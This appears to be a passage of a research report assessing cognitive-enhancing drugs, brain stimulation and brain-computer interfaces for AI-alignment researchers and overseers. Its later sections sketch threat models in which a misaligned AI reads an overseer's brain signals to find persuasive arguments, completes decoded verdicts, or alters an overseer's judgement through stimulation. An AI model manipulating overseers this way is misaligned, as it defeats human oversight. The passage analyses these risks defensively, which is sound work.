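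Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart. They took a different capsule at each, in varying order, containing 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which capsule was being taken. After 90 minutes, the volunteers tried eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items, each of them twice. A screen showed the total weight and value, so they needed little arithmetic. They had four minutes for each attempt and almost never ran out of time.

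The volunteers found the best combination in about half their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less on average. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer with amphetamine, and they moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and might have been due to chance. Volunteers on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as those on the placebo spent on the hardest.

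All three drugs reduced the quality of this effort, which Bowman and colleagues measured as the value each move added to the bag. The drop was as large as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first full bag also had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were searching less systematically from the start.

The drugs affected people very differently, which the averages don't show. Volunteers who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average moves on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's relative performance on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for amphetamine. Day-to-day luck alone would bring good performers back towards the average, but not below it.

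This reversal is less well supported than the overall fall in quality, which appeared with all three drugs. Amphetamine and methylphenidate act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Relative performance on amphetamine closely matched that on modafinil, which acts differently. Bowman and colleagues had also made no predictions in advance.

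#### Chess and exams

In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), 39 men played 15-minute chess games against a computer program adjusted to their strength. On different days they took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three drugs made them think for longer, so they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs had no effect on the players' scores. But modafinil and methylphenidate did improve scores when the researchers excluded the 183 games players lost on time, or adjusted for game length.

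The European College of Neuropsychopharmacology's press release *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017) emphasises the corrected result, a gain of about 0.05 points per game. That is roughly the advantage of always playing white, and is worth about 35 Elo points against an evenly matched opponent. If an overseer gained 35 Elo points at one of the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, its chance of beating an AI rated 400 points higher would rise from 9% to 11%.

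Excluding losses on time may still overstate the drugs' benefit, because players probably lose on time most often in difficult positions. If a drug caused more of the difficult games to be lost on time, excluding those losses would leave an easier set of games and raise the average score even if nobody had played better. The researchers think the drugs encourage more reflective decisions, which help when there is enough time. But the knapsack volunteers had plenty of time, and thinking for longer did not improve their answers.

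Exams are closer to what most people hope the drugs will help with. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) gave 75 students four short texts to study and examined them the next day. Some students took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest took only placebos. Their average grades were 6.6, 7.0 and 6.4 out of 10 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. The data are too weak to support the title, because each group had only about 25 students, and a trial would need around 360 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.21.

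Modafinil has somewhat better support on demanding tasks. Roberts and colleagues note that the 2015 review found more consistent benefits as tasks became more complex. But modafinil made people worse at Bowman and colleagues' task, which was more complex than most.

### Why the same pill helps some people and not others

Many researchers think that dopamine and noradrenaline affect performance along an inverted U, so that people do worse with either too little or too much. If so, a drug that raises these levels could help some people and harm others. Suppose, on an invented scale, that performance peaks at a level of 10 and falls off equally on either side, and that a pill adds 2 to everyone's level. Someone who starts at 7 moves to 9 and improves. Someone at 9 moves to 11 and performs the same as before. Someone already at 10 moves to 12 and gets worse.

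Studies of learning support this idea. *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning* reports that methylphenidate's effect on how people adapt to changed rewards depends on how much dopamine their brains can make. In *Effects of methylphenidate on reinforcement learning depend on working memory capacity*, the drug's effect varied with working memory capacity, which correlates with dopamine production. One explanation is that methylphenidate prolongs useful bursts of dopamine in people who make little of it. In people who make a lot, it may raise the background level so much that the bursts no longer stand out.

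Alignment researchers have already done well on demanding cognitive work, so they may be more likely than most people to have little to gain. Nobody can yet reliably predict which of them a drug would help. Sambeth and colleagues found that a memory test taken beforehand did not predict who would benefit, and Bowman and colleagues could not predict the drugs' effects on the knapsack problem from four standard tests. A researcher could compare a drug with identical-looking placebos over several weeks, without knowing which was which until the end. This would be more reliable than going by how the drug feels. Kay and colleagues cite evidence that strong performers can do worse on stimulants while believing they have improved.

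Stimulants appear to help people more when they are short of sleep. In the children's data that Kay and colleagues analysed, stimulants were associated with better school grades among children who slept too little, and with better scores on every cognitive measure among those with ADHD. Well-rested children without ADHD who took stimulants responded faster but did not get better grades or more correct answers. The children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, but trials in adults also find larger benefits after lost sleep. According to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 meta-analysis concerned with military personnel, caffeine improved vigilance and speed of response after sleep loss by 0.73 standard deviations, more than three times methylphenidate's average effect in rested people.

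Such drugs can temporarily restore some of the performance lost to tiredness. *Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (2010), a review of earlier trials, found that repeated doses of modafinil kept people awake during prolonged sleep deprivation but did not stop their performance from deteriorating. The drug may also have made them overconfident, which would be especially harmful in someone checking an AI's research. Reviewers of AI-written code are already almost as confident after missing a defect as after fixing one.

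### Electricity, magnetism and ultrasound

Brain stimulation could in principle be more selective than a drug, which reaches the whole brain. The simplest method is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes brain cells slightly more or less likely to fire, but does not make them fire by itself. Researchers usually combine it with mental exercises, hoping the brain will learn more from the practice.

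*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone did the same training, some with real stimulation and others wearing electrodes that delivered no lasting current. Real stimulation improved working memory by a further 0.19 standard deviations. The gain was significant on tasks people had practised. It was smaller and not significant on other working memory tasks, although the difference between the two gains was not significant either. A researcher would need the gain to carry over to tasks quite unlike the training, but the meta-analysis covered only tests of working memory.

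Another approach, alternating current stimulation (tACS), tries to strengthen the brain's natural rhythms. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation* describes an experiment, large for its field, that tested working memory in three ways and found no reliable effect from stimulating either of two brain areas. The conclusions of an earlier meta-analysis of this kind of stimulation were moderately optimistic. The results may differ because of the choice of rhythm, since Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation at the Individual Alpha Frequency*, report potential value for working memory when the current matches one of the person's own brain rhythms.

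Magnetic stimulation is stronger. A coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which induce enough current in the brain's outer layer to make cells fire. Doctors use it to treat depression. In 2014 a team at Northwestern University stimulated 16 healthy adults on five consecutive days and reported that the participants became better at remembering which words went with which faces. In 2020 researchers at Monash University in Australia reported that several days of similar stimulation changed connections in the brain without improving this kind of memory.

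Focused ultrasound can target a small area deep in the brain, which scalp electrodes and magnetic coils cannot do. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation enhances semantic memory*, Jung, Atkinson-Clement and colleagues (2026) aimed it at a region that stores general knowledge. Twenty-two volunteers judged which of two things was more closely related to a third, as milk is to a cow. After 80 seconds of ultrasound, their accuracy rose by about 6% of its starting level. It rose significantly less when the team aimed the ultrasound at a fluid-filled cavity in the brain instead, and the volunteers did not get better at matching visual patterns.

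This is a well-controlled early result, but the evidence for a difference between the two targets is weak (p = 0.035). Jung and colleagues also report that grey matter in the target region had grown by the next scan, which is surprising after 80 seconds of stimulation. Larger trials would need to confirm both findings. Even if they did, answering easy questions about cows and milk faster or more accurately is very different from having better scientific judgement. Implanted electrodes can also reach deep areas, but they require surgery.

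### From a test score to research output

Multiplying methylphenidate's overall effect of 0.21 by 15 converts it into points on a scale like that of an IQ test:

0.21 × 15 ≈ 3 points

The figure for modafinil is about 2 points. A gain of 3 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The conversion probably overstates the drugs' effects, because most participants were young adults, many of them students. Their scores vary less than the whole population's, so a given improvement is a larger fraction of the spread.

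Gains on narrow tests like these are not equivalent to a 3-point gain in IQ. Methylphenidate's largest effect is on recall, which is less useful to researchers because they can look up results they forget.

Even a real gain in reasoning would probably have a smaller effect on research output, which also depends on knowledge, choice of problem, colleagues and luck. Suppose output correlated at 0.3 with reasoning scores, entirely because better reasoning produces better research. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations in reasoning would then raise output by 0.3 × 0.21, or about 0.06 standard deviations. This would move a researcher from the median among their colleagues to about the 52.5th percentile. The effect would also wear off with the drug, usually within hours.

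Extra working time might add more. An extra half hour of productive work adds 6% to an eight-hour day. But Bowman and colleagues' volunteers worked longer without getting better results, so a researcher would have to check whether the extra work was any good.

Sustained attention is the most promising target, because people who check AI's work become less vigilant as the hours pass. Methylphenidate improved it by 0.42 standard deviations, and caffeine also improved it in Repantis and colleagues' trial. Experimenters could test this directly and cheaply by giving code reviewers caffeine, methylphenidate or a placebo, then measuring how many planted defects they caught and how confident they were when they missed one.

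*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of caffeine, methylphenidate, modafinil, computer training, exercise and sleep, concludes that the drugs are no more effective than the non-drug methods. A researcher who sleeps six hours a night is probably better off trying an earlier bedtime than a drug.

### Algernon's law

A general argument, which Yudkowsky called Algernon's law, suggests that drugs will disappoint. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant, but only for a few months. The argument is that intelligence helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If a simple chemical change could have made them much more intelligent without any drawback, some people would have been born with it by chance and had more descendants, and everyone would have it by now. Any simple change that greatly increases intelligence therefore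 probably has a drawback, or would have had one in the past.

The inverted U fits this argument. If evolution has already set most people's dopamine near the optimal level, adding more will mainly help people whose levels are unusually low.

The law has exceptions, which Bostrom and Sandberg set out in a separate essay on evolution and human enhancement. Some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors matter much less now. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a change that made it use more would have been dangerous in a famine but is tolerable for someone with plenty of food. Evolution also selects for having descendants, not for doing good research. A person might accept a change that made them less interested in status or company if it helped them concentrate on a proof. Finally, evolution works slowly and by small steps from what already exists, so it could not have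 produced an implant and has had little time to adapt people to reading, mathematics or office work.

Caffeine is an example of the first exception. Sleepiness keeps people from using up energy and missing rest, but a researcher with a deadline may reasonably use caffeine to postpone sleepiness and accept a worse night's sleep.

Algernon's law allows for small gains and for gains that come with drawbacks, and it does not set a limit on human intelligence. People already differ enormously in ability, so much higher levels are biologically possible. The law suggests only that a single pill is unlikely to produce them. The poor results so far do not prove the law, because drug companies look for treatments for diseases and have made little effort to find drugs that make healthy people smarter.

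### Side effects, the law and new drugs

Stimulants' side effects are common and mostly mild. In *Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations*, a meta-analysis of trials in patients, people taking stimulants were about twice as likely to report insomnia as those on a placebo, and more than three times as likely to lose their appetite. Anxiety was 23% more common, and heart rate rose by almost four beats a minute. Insomnia is a particular problem here because a drug that makes a rested person sleep an hour less may leave them worse off overall.

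Methylphenidate and amphetamine also have a high potential for abuse, and overdoses can cause hallucinations, paranoia and seizures. Modafinil seems safer in both respects, though it often causes headaches, nausea and anxiety. Sharif, Guirguis and colleagues (2021), in *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, list tolerance and dependence among the possible effects of stimulants. They also describe students buying drugs online who have no way to know what the pills contain. Trials in healthy people have mostly tested single doses, so they provide little evidence about how years of daily use would affect a researcher's health or judgement.

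International drug conventions strictly control amphetamine and methylphenidate, and people generally need a prescription for either. Modafinil is a controlled drug in the United States. In the United Kingdom, supplying it without a prescription is illegal but possessing it is not, according to *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*. A doctor may prescribe any of these drugs for an unapproved purpose but may well refuse a healthy person. An AI company could not hand them out, and encouraging their use would put pressure on staff who did not want them. The public can already buy tDCS devices. Focused ultrasound would need several more years of trials before a researcher could sensibly use it at work.

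The new drugs closest to general use look little better than existing ones. Takeda's oveporexton, which imitates a natural chemical that keeps people awake, succeeded in late-stage trials for narcolepsy in 2025. It might help tired people, but existing drugs already keep people awake. Boehringer Ingelheim's iclepertin had a more relevant aim, to improve thinking in people with schizophrenia, but it failed in late-stage trials the same year. Some people take tiny doses of psychedelics to try to think better, but the results of controlled trials are mixed and inconclusive, according to *Effects of psychedelic microdosing on cognitive functions* (2025), a meta-analysis of 14 studies. Sellers have marketed racetams as "smart drugs" for decades, but there is hardly any good evidence on whether they work. Roberts and colleagues wanted to include them but found only one suitable study.

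A better drug may exist, but finding it, testing it and getting it approved would probably take about ten years. If the median wait for transformative AI is four years, a drug search started now would have an 18% chance of finishing first. If the median wait is 14 years, the chance would be 61%.

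## What could a brain-computer interface add to a researcher's work?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) could in principle do things no drug can, such as connect a person's brain directly to a computer or to another brain. But current implants are designed to restore lost movement and speech, and a healthy researcher would benefit only if the technology could do more than that.

### From neuron to computer and back

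Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode very close to a neuron can pick them up. Vance's *The Merge* describes how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink in January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. A coin-sized device attached to the threads sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.

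Software then decodes the signals. The user tries to make a series of known movements while the computer records which neurons fire. A statistical model learns which firing patterns go with which movements, and can then infer the intended movement from the pattern alone. Speech implants work the same way, except that the user tries to speak. The model estimates the sounds, and a language model turns them into the most likely words.

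Brain-computer interfaces can also send signals into the brain, because a small current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which artificial touch sensations helped a person control a robotic arm. Some implants for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease record brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response. A stroke patient controlled a computer through an implant from the German company Cortec that also stimulated his brain to help him recover movement (Alexander, *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*).

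Electrodes inside the cortex can detect single neurons, but they damage the tissue they enter. A grid laid on the brain's surface does less damage but picks up the blended activity of many neurons. Doctors thread Synchron's Stentrode through a blood vessel, so they don't have to open the skull, but the device sits further from the neurons and has far fewer electrodes.

### Implants in people

| Device | Position | Electrodes | People implanted | Stage in the United States |
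|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved, November 2026 |
| BrainGate (universities and hospitals) | In the cortex | 256 in recent studies | A small number since 2004 | Research trial |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | 421 | First long-term user, June 2026 | Early feasibility study |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel | 12 to 16 | 10 in its early trials | Preparing a pivotal trial, June 2026 |
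| Precision Layer 7 | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | Dozens, for short periods | Cleared in 2025 for up to 30 days' use |

A pivotal trial is the study a company relies on when it applies to sell a device. Neuralink's trial, LINK, is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses them. The company did not announce how many people will take part or when the trial will end, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Synchron has raised $200 million, partly to fund a pivotal trial of its own, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026).

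Neuralink's users mostly control a cursor. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), several have exceeded 8 to 10 bits per second, the company's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse, and one did so within a week. Others have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation.

In BrainGate's *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people typed by attempting to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard, after calibrating the system with as few as 30 sentences. The faster typist reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute. He got 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. An earlier BrainGate implant that decoded imagined handwriting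 had reached 90 characters a minute.

Speech is faster. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, talks through a BrainGate implant, and in 2025 his research team gave his average speed as about 56 words a minute. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can now talk through it for twelve hours at a stretch. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first user of its implant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had chosen her own words and spoken to her grandchildren by telephone through it. The company quotes two sentences that the system decoded perfectly, but it did not announce a speed or an overall error rate.

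The hardware can fail. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled out in the weeks after surgery, leaving only about 15% of his electrodes working. Neuralink changed the software, and on the 133rd day he set a personal record of 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The company also changed its surgical method, and Live in the Future found no report of the same problem in the second patient. Even Arbaugh's implant is less than three years old, so nobody knows how well these threads work after ten years.

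China has its own programmes. In March 2025, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted flexible electrodes in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games with them. By then, a Beijing group had placed its Beinao-1 device, which rests on the membrane around the brain, in three patients. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it would try to connect with neurons using molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, with no implant in the brain tissue. Avoiding an implant would remove the main objection to giving a BCI to a healthy person, but the company presented the work as long-term research.

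### How fast is ten bits per second?

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Someone who picks one of 32 equally likely letters and symbols without error conveys 5 bits, because 2^5 = 32. Mistakes reduce the amount. For a BCI that offers N equally likely options, the usual formula is

R = s × [log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))]

R is the rate in bits per second, s is the number of selections per second, and P is the proportion of selections that are correct. With 32 options, one selection per second and 90% accuracy, R is about 4.0 bits per second, compared with 5 if every selection were correct. Users must also fix their mistakes. *Exploring Combinations of Different Color and Facial Expression Stimuli for Gaze-Independent BCIs* accounts for this by multiplying R by one minus twice the error rate, since each error requires two more selections.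 This reduces the rate to 3.2 bits per second.

Language needs a different calculation, because letters are not equally likely. After "brain-comp", almost any reader can guess the next three letters, so they convey very little. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries about one bit per character once a reader takes the context into account. Typists count five characters to a word, so 40 words a minute is

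40 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.3 characters per second ≈ 3.3 bits per second.

The table applies the same conversion to the other speeds.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing with BrainGate's implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing with Neuralink's implant | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speaking with BrainGate's implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary speech | 150 | 12.5 |
| Moving a cursor with Neuralink's implant | Not applicable | 8 to 10 |
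| Moving a cursor with a mouse | Not applicable | 8 to 10 |

Cursor control looks better than decoded speech mainly because of how it is tested. Users click on targets that appear at random, so each click is unpredictable, and a correct click on a grid of 1,024 squares counts as the full 10 bits.

Published rates for language vary just as much with the method. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 39 bits per second for speech, an average across 17 languages. The underlying study predicted each syllable only from the one before it, so it treats speech as less predictable than it is to a listener following the conversation. Live in the Future credits BrainGate's typing implant with 5.8 bits per second, or nearly 16 bits per word, as if each word were a free choice from more than 50,000. A rate in bits per second is therefore useful for comparing two devices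 on the same test, but rather misleading otherwise.

#### The 200-bit sheep

Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that Connexus transferred more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate in BrainGate's and Neuralink's human trials.

In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026) played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex, and had software guess the tones. They then calculated the mutual information between the real tones and the guesses, which is how much the guesses reduce uncertainty about the tones. They also estimate about 10 bits per second for surface grids and 1 for implants in blood vessels, though they all work for or with a company that sells a rival design. The sheep experiment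 is a reasonable test of the electrodes, but a person using a BCI has to think of something to say, whereas a loudspeaker can present new information as quickly as the experimenters like.

Arbaugh's record also suggests that something other than the number of electrodes already limits cursor control. He reached 9.51 bits per second with roughly 150 working electrodes, about as fast as other users with many more. More electrodes do make decoding more accurate and reliable, and speech needs more of them than a cursor does.

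### Does output speed limit research?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people's total output of information is about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. The output figure is a rough average over activities such as typing, speaking, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. The input figure comes mostly from the eye. Each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*.

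The estimate counts only choices that affect the result of the task, such as which key someone presses, but not how hard. If people can choose what to do next at only about 10 bits per second, a better connection to the computer cannot raise their output much. Zheng and Meister suggest, half jokingly, that an advanced Neuralink implant would do about as well for communication as a telephone call.

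People dispute the estimate of 10 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Paradromics' chief executive, Angle, says instead that behaviour rarely exceeds 50 bits per second, and puts speech at about 40. Paradromics also points out that coordinating the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second, which the estimate leaves out because those movements all serve a single choice. The company has a commercial interest in a high limit, but the point is sound. A pianist or a surgeon controls far more than 10 bits of movement each second, though little of that control would help somebody judge a research paper.

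A more serious objection is that every measurement so far has used a natural body. If thoughts form faster than hands and mouths can express them, tests of hands and mouths would not reveal it. Jiang accepts this and says the speed of any hidden stream of thought is still an open question. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace. The main rhythms of mammals' brains have hardly changed as their brains grew several thousand times larger. This is suggestive at best, since brain rhythms do not measure how quickly anyone has ideas.

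Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second also measures the speed of a person's output, not its quality or the amount of thinking behind it. A mathematician who works for an hour and writes down one line is far below that rate, but the hour may still have been well spent.

A 10,000-word paper takes a little over four hours to type at 40 words a minute. With a brain-computer interface that produced 140 words a minute, it would take 71 minutes. If the whole project took 500 hours, the three or so hours saved would be 0.6% of the work. Someone who writes 1,000 words of instructions to AI agents each day would save 18 minutes, or nearly 4% of an eight-hour day, but could save as much by dictating them.

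The case for an implant is even weaker for taking in information, which is how people who check AI's work spend most of their time. The optic nerve already carries about ten million bits per second, and ordinary reading, at 240 words a minute, uses only 20. Reviewers who miss a defect in an agent's code have usually looked at the code that contains it.

### Implants that might improve thinking itself

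Beyond faster typing, Musk expects implants to end up "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. To do this, an implant would have to change what happens between seeing a problem and answering it. Researchers have begun work on three ways to do so.

**Memory prostheses** are the closest to a demonstrated benefit in people. In 2018, a team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The team modelled the firing patterns that occurred when each patient successfully memorised pictures. Stimulating the hippocampus with those patterns improved patients' memory for pictures by about 35%. The same year, a group led from the University of Pennsylvania trained software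 to detect when a patient was about to fail to memorise a word, and stimulated the side of the brain only at those moments. The 25 patients recalled about 15% more words.

These are real gains from brief stimulation, but epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have restored what a healthy person already has. No one would operate on a healthy volunteer to find out. A researcher can also store pictures and word lists on a computer.

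A brain-computer interface could add **links between distant brain areas**. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that white matter, the insulated fibres that connect distant neurons, takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These fibres use a lot of space and energy, so they are unlikely to have evolved in such numbers unless long-range communication was important for thinking. Metal wires and optical fibres are thinner and faster than these fibres. He proposes placing millions of electrodes in several areas and connecting them to one another. The areas would be left to learn how to use the new connections, as they did with the natural ones.

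In the closest experiment, from 2013, researchers at the University of Kansas damaged the motor cortex of rats, then linked an area in front of it to one behind it, so that a pulse in the first triggered stimulation of the second. The rats recovered much of their ability to reach for food. One artificial connection can therefore help compensate for an injury, but that is still far from improving a healthy brain.

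**Links between two brains** would let people share what they cannot put into words. In 2019 a group at the University of Washington connected people in groups of three, without surgery, to play a game like Tetris. Two people in each group could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. A computer read each decision from their brain waves and passed it to the third person by magnetic stimulation, which produced a flash of light for "yes". The groups made the right move about 81% of the time. Each sender transmitted only one bit per decision, and could have done so faster by nodding.

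Benson-Tilsen thinks a useful link between two brains would need perhaps a hundredth as many connections as one within a single brain, and that this makes it worth trying. He is not sure it would make anyone much better at philosophy. Two colleagues with a whiteboard can already share a great deal, and often they are stuck because neither has the idea they need.

#### What stands in the way

According to Benson-Tilsen, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. The million figure is a guess, but not an unreasonably high one, since the largest natural link between the two halves of the brain has around 200 million fibres.

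Neuralink's progress gives a rough idea of how quickly electrode counts might grow. Its first implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, and Musk promised a successor with three times the "capability" by the end of 2026. If that means three times the electrodes, and the number keeps tripling every three years, it would pass 10,000 about six years after the first implant and a million after about nineteen.

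Adding electrodes also adds damage. Benson-Tilsen calls the ratio of neurons an electrode kills to neurons it records the "butcher number", and says that today's electrodes kill more than they record. A thousand electrodes do little harm to a brain with 86 billion neurons, but a million packed into the areas used for thinking might do a lot. Neuralink was granted a patent on a possible solution on 17 November 2026. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes lab-grown neurons that would sit on top of the cortex and send their own fibres down into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would control them. A patent does not require a working device, and the idea is probably at least five years old, since two of the twelve inventors left to found another company in 2021.

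The hardest obstacle, which even perfect electrodes would not remove, is that nobody knows how to write a program that takes in the activity of neurons and returns activity that improves a person's reasoning. The memory experiments avoided this problem by replaying patterns the brain had already produced, but no such recording exists for an insight nobody has had. Benson-Tilsen therefore dismisses most BCIs and has some hope for links between brain tissues, which need no program. However, electrodes linking the tissues would not reproduce the two-way feedback that helps neurons learn through natural connections.

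Uploading knowledge runs into a similar problem. For skills such as playing the piano, Jiang argues that one person's pattern of brain activity would not suit another person's hands, muscles and senses. Stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. He does not discuss factual or abstract knowledge. Such knowledge does not depend on the hands, but each brain stores it differently, mixed up with everything else the person knows.

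### Using brain data to train or supervise AI

A brain-computer interface might help with alignment by giving AI developers better information about what people think of a model's behaviour, even if it did not improve researchers' abilities. Developers usually ask a person which of two answers is better, and that choice provides at most one bit of information. The person's brain activity might show that they found an answer funny, slightly dishonest and too long.

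*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* records a two-hour Foresight Institute meeting at which 16 specialists sorted ideas of this kind into six groups. Two of these concern training data. Developers might use recordings of brain activity to teach a model how people represent values, or use people's live reactions as the reward a model learns to increase. Later that year, another Foresight group proposed training a model on brain data to stand in for human evaluators. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5* proposes forcing an advanced AI's thoughts through a bottleneck that can represent only states a human brain could have. The group expected initial tests to be fairly cheap.

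Richer data would help where people know what they think but cannot easily express it, but not where they are wrong. If a reviewer finds a flawed safety argument convincing, even a perfect recording of the reviewer's brain would only show someone being convinced. Most of the hard problems in supervising alignment research involve this kind of error. The bottleneck has a different weakness, which is that human brains can represent a plan to deceive someone.

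Real-time oversight has a similar limit. Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* proposes to examine whether, within five years, BCIs could let humans intervene faster. The idea has some basis. The brain produces a recognisable electrical response within a fraction of a second of noticing a mistake, and in 2017 researchers at MIT and Boston University used this response to correct a robot that was sorting objects. A person wearing an electrode cap watched the robot and did not have to press anything.

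But the response appears only if the person notices the mistake. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who missed a hidden defect were confident in the finished code, so their brains would presumably have registered no error. Skipping the button press saves a few tenths of a second, which could be useful with a robot arm but hardly matters with a research agent, because its work takes minutes or hours to understand.

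Jiang also warns that a powerful BCI would detect words a person considered and rejected, actions they prepared and cancelled, and feelings they would not endorse. Approval has to be deliberate. An overseer who briefly agreed halfway through an argument, then found a flaw in it, has not approved anything, and a system that acted on that brief agreement would be worse than one that waited for the overseer to press a button. Requiring confirmation solves this problem but loses most of the speed gained by using a BCI.

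A more promising use is to monitor the human overseer instead of the AI. Brain signals carry information about fatigue and attention, and lapses of attention are a known reason people miss an AI's mistakes. A headset that detected that a reviewer was getting tired could prompt a break or send the work to someone else. It would not require surgery or a theory of human values. It is not known whether the headset would work better than a timer, but this would be easy to test.

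### A new way to influence people

Connecting overseers' brains to the systems they oversee could also make oversight less safe. How much less depends on which way the signals go.

If the interface only reads brain activity, an AI that could see a person's reactions would quickly learn which arguments, tones and omissions made that person relax. Rewarding a model for signs of approval would encourage any method that produced them. Models already learn from far less informative signals to tell raters what they want to hear. Without such an interface, an overseer can at least keep a doubt private until they have thought it through.

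Decoding introduces a less obvious risk, which is that the software may supply part of the user's message. BrainGate's typing implant cleans up the user's sentences with a language model, in this case a simple statistical one that predicts words from the few before them. Better predictions make an implant faster because the user has to supply less, but more of the message then comes from the predictor. When an overseer writes a verdict on an AI, another AI might finish the sentence. A healthy person with a keyboard has this problem only if they choose to use predictive text.

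Interfaces that write to the brain are more dangerous than those that only read from it. Electrical stimulation for Parkinson's disease has made some patients manic or impulsive, and they do not always notice the change. A misaligned AI that controlled the stimulation might be able to alter its overseer's judgement directly, without having to persuade them. An implant that improved thinking would almost certainly have to write to the brain, so the most useful devices would also need the most protection.

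None of this rules out BCIs. AI can already influence people through text, and a read-only device would add little to that influence if it stored its data where the supervised AI couldn't reach it. Engineers could also build fixed limits on stimulation into the hardware. But these safeguards would have to hold against an AI that may not be trustworthy, whereas an overseer using an ordinary screen can always look away.

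### When could healthy researchers have one?

Neuralink's pivotal trial will follow people for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If recruitment takes a year and the regulator takes another year to review the results, people with ALS might be able to get the implant outside a trial around the end of 2030. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe in patients. If trials in healthy people took another four years, the total lead time for enhancement implants would be about eight years.

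Regulators weigh risks against benefits, and the balance is quite different for a healthy person. Arbaugh had been tapping a screen with a stick in his mouth, so for him, being able to control a cursor as well as with a mouse was worth the risk of bleeding or infection in the brain. A researcher who can already use a mouse would take the same risk without that benefit.

The next table combines these guesses with the rule for the chance that a route arrives before transformative AI. For each kind of brain link, it adds six years of trials to the time needed to reach 10,000 or a million electrodes if the number of electrodes triples every three years.

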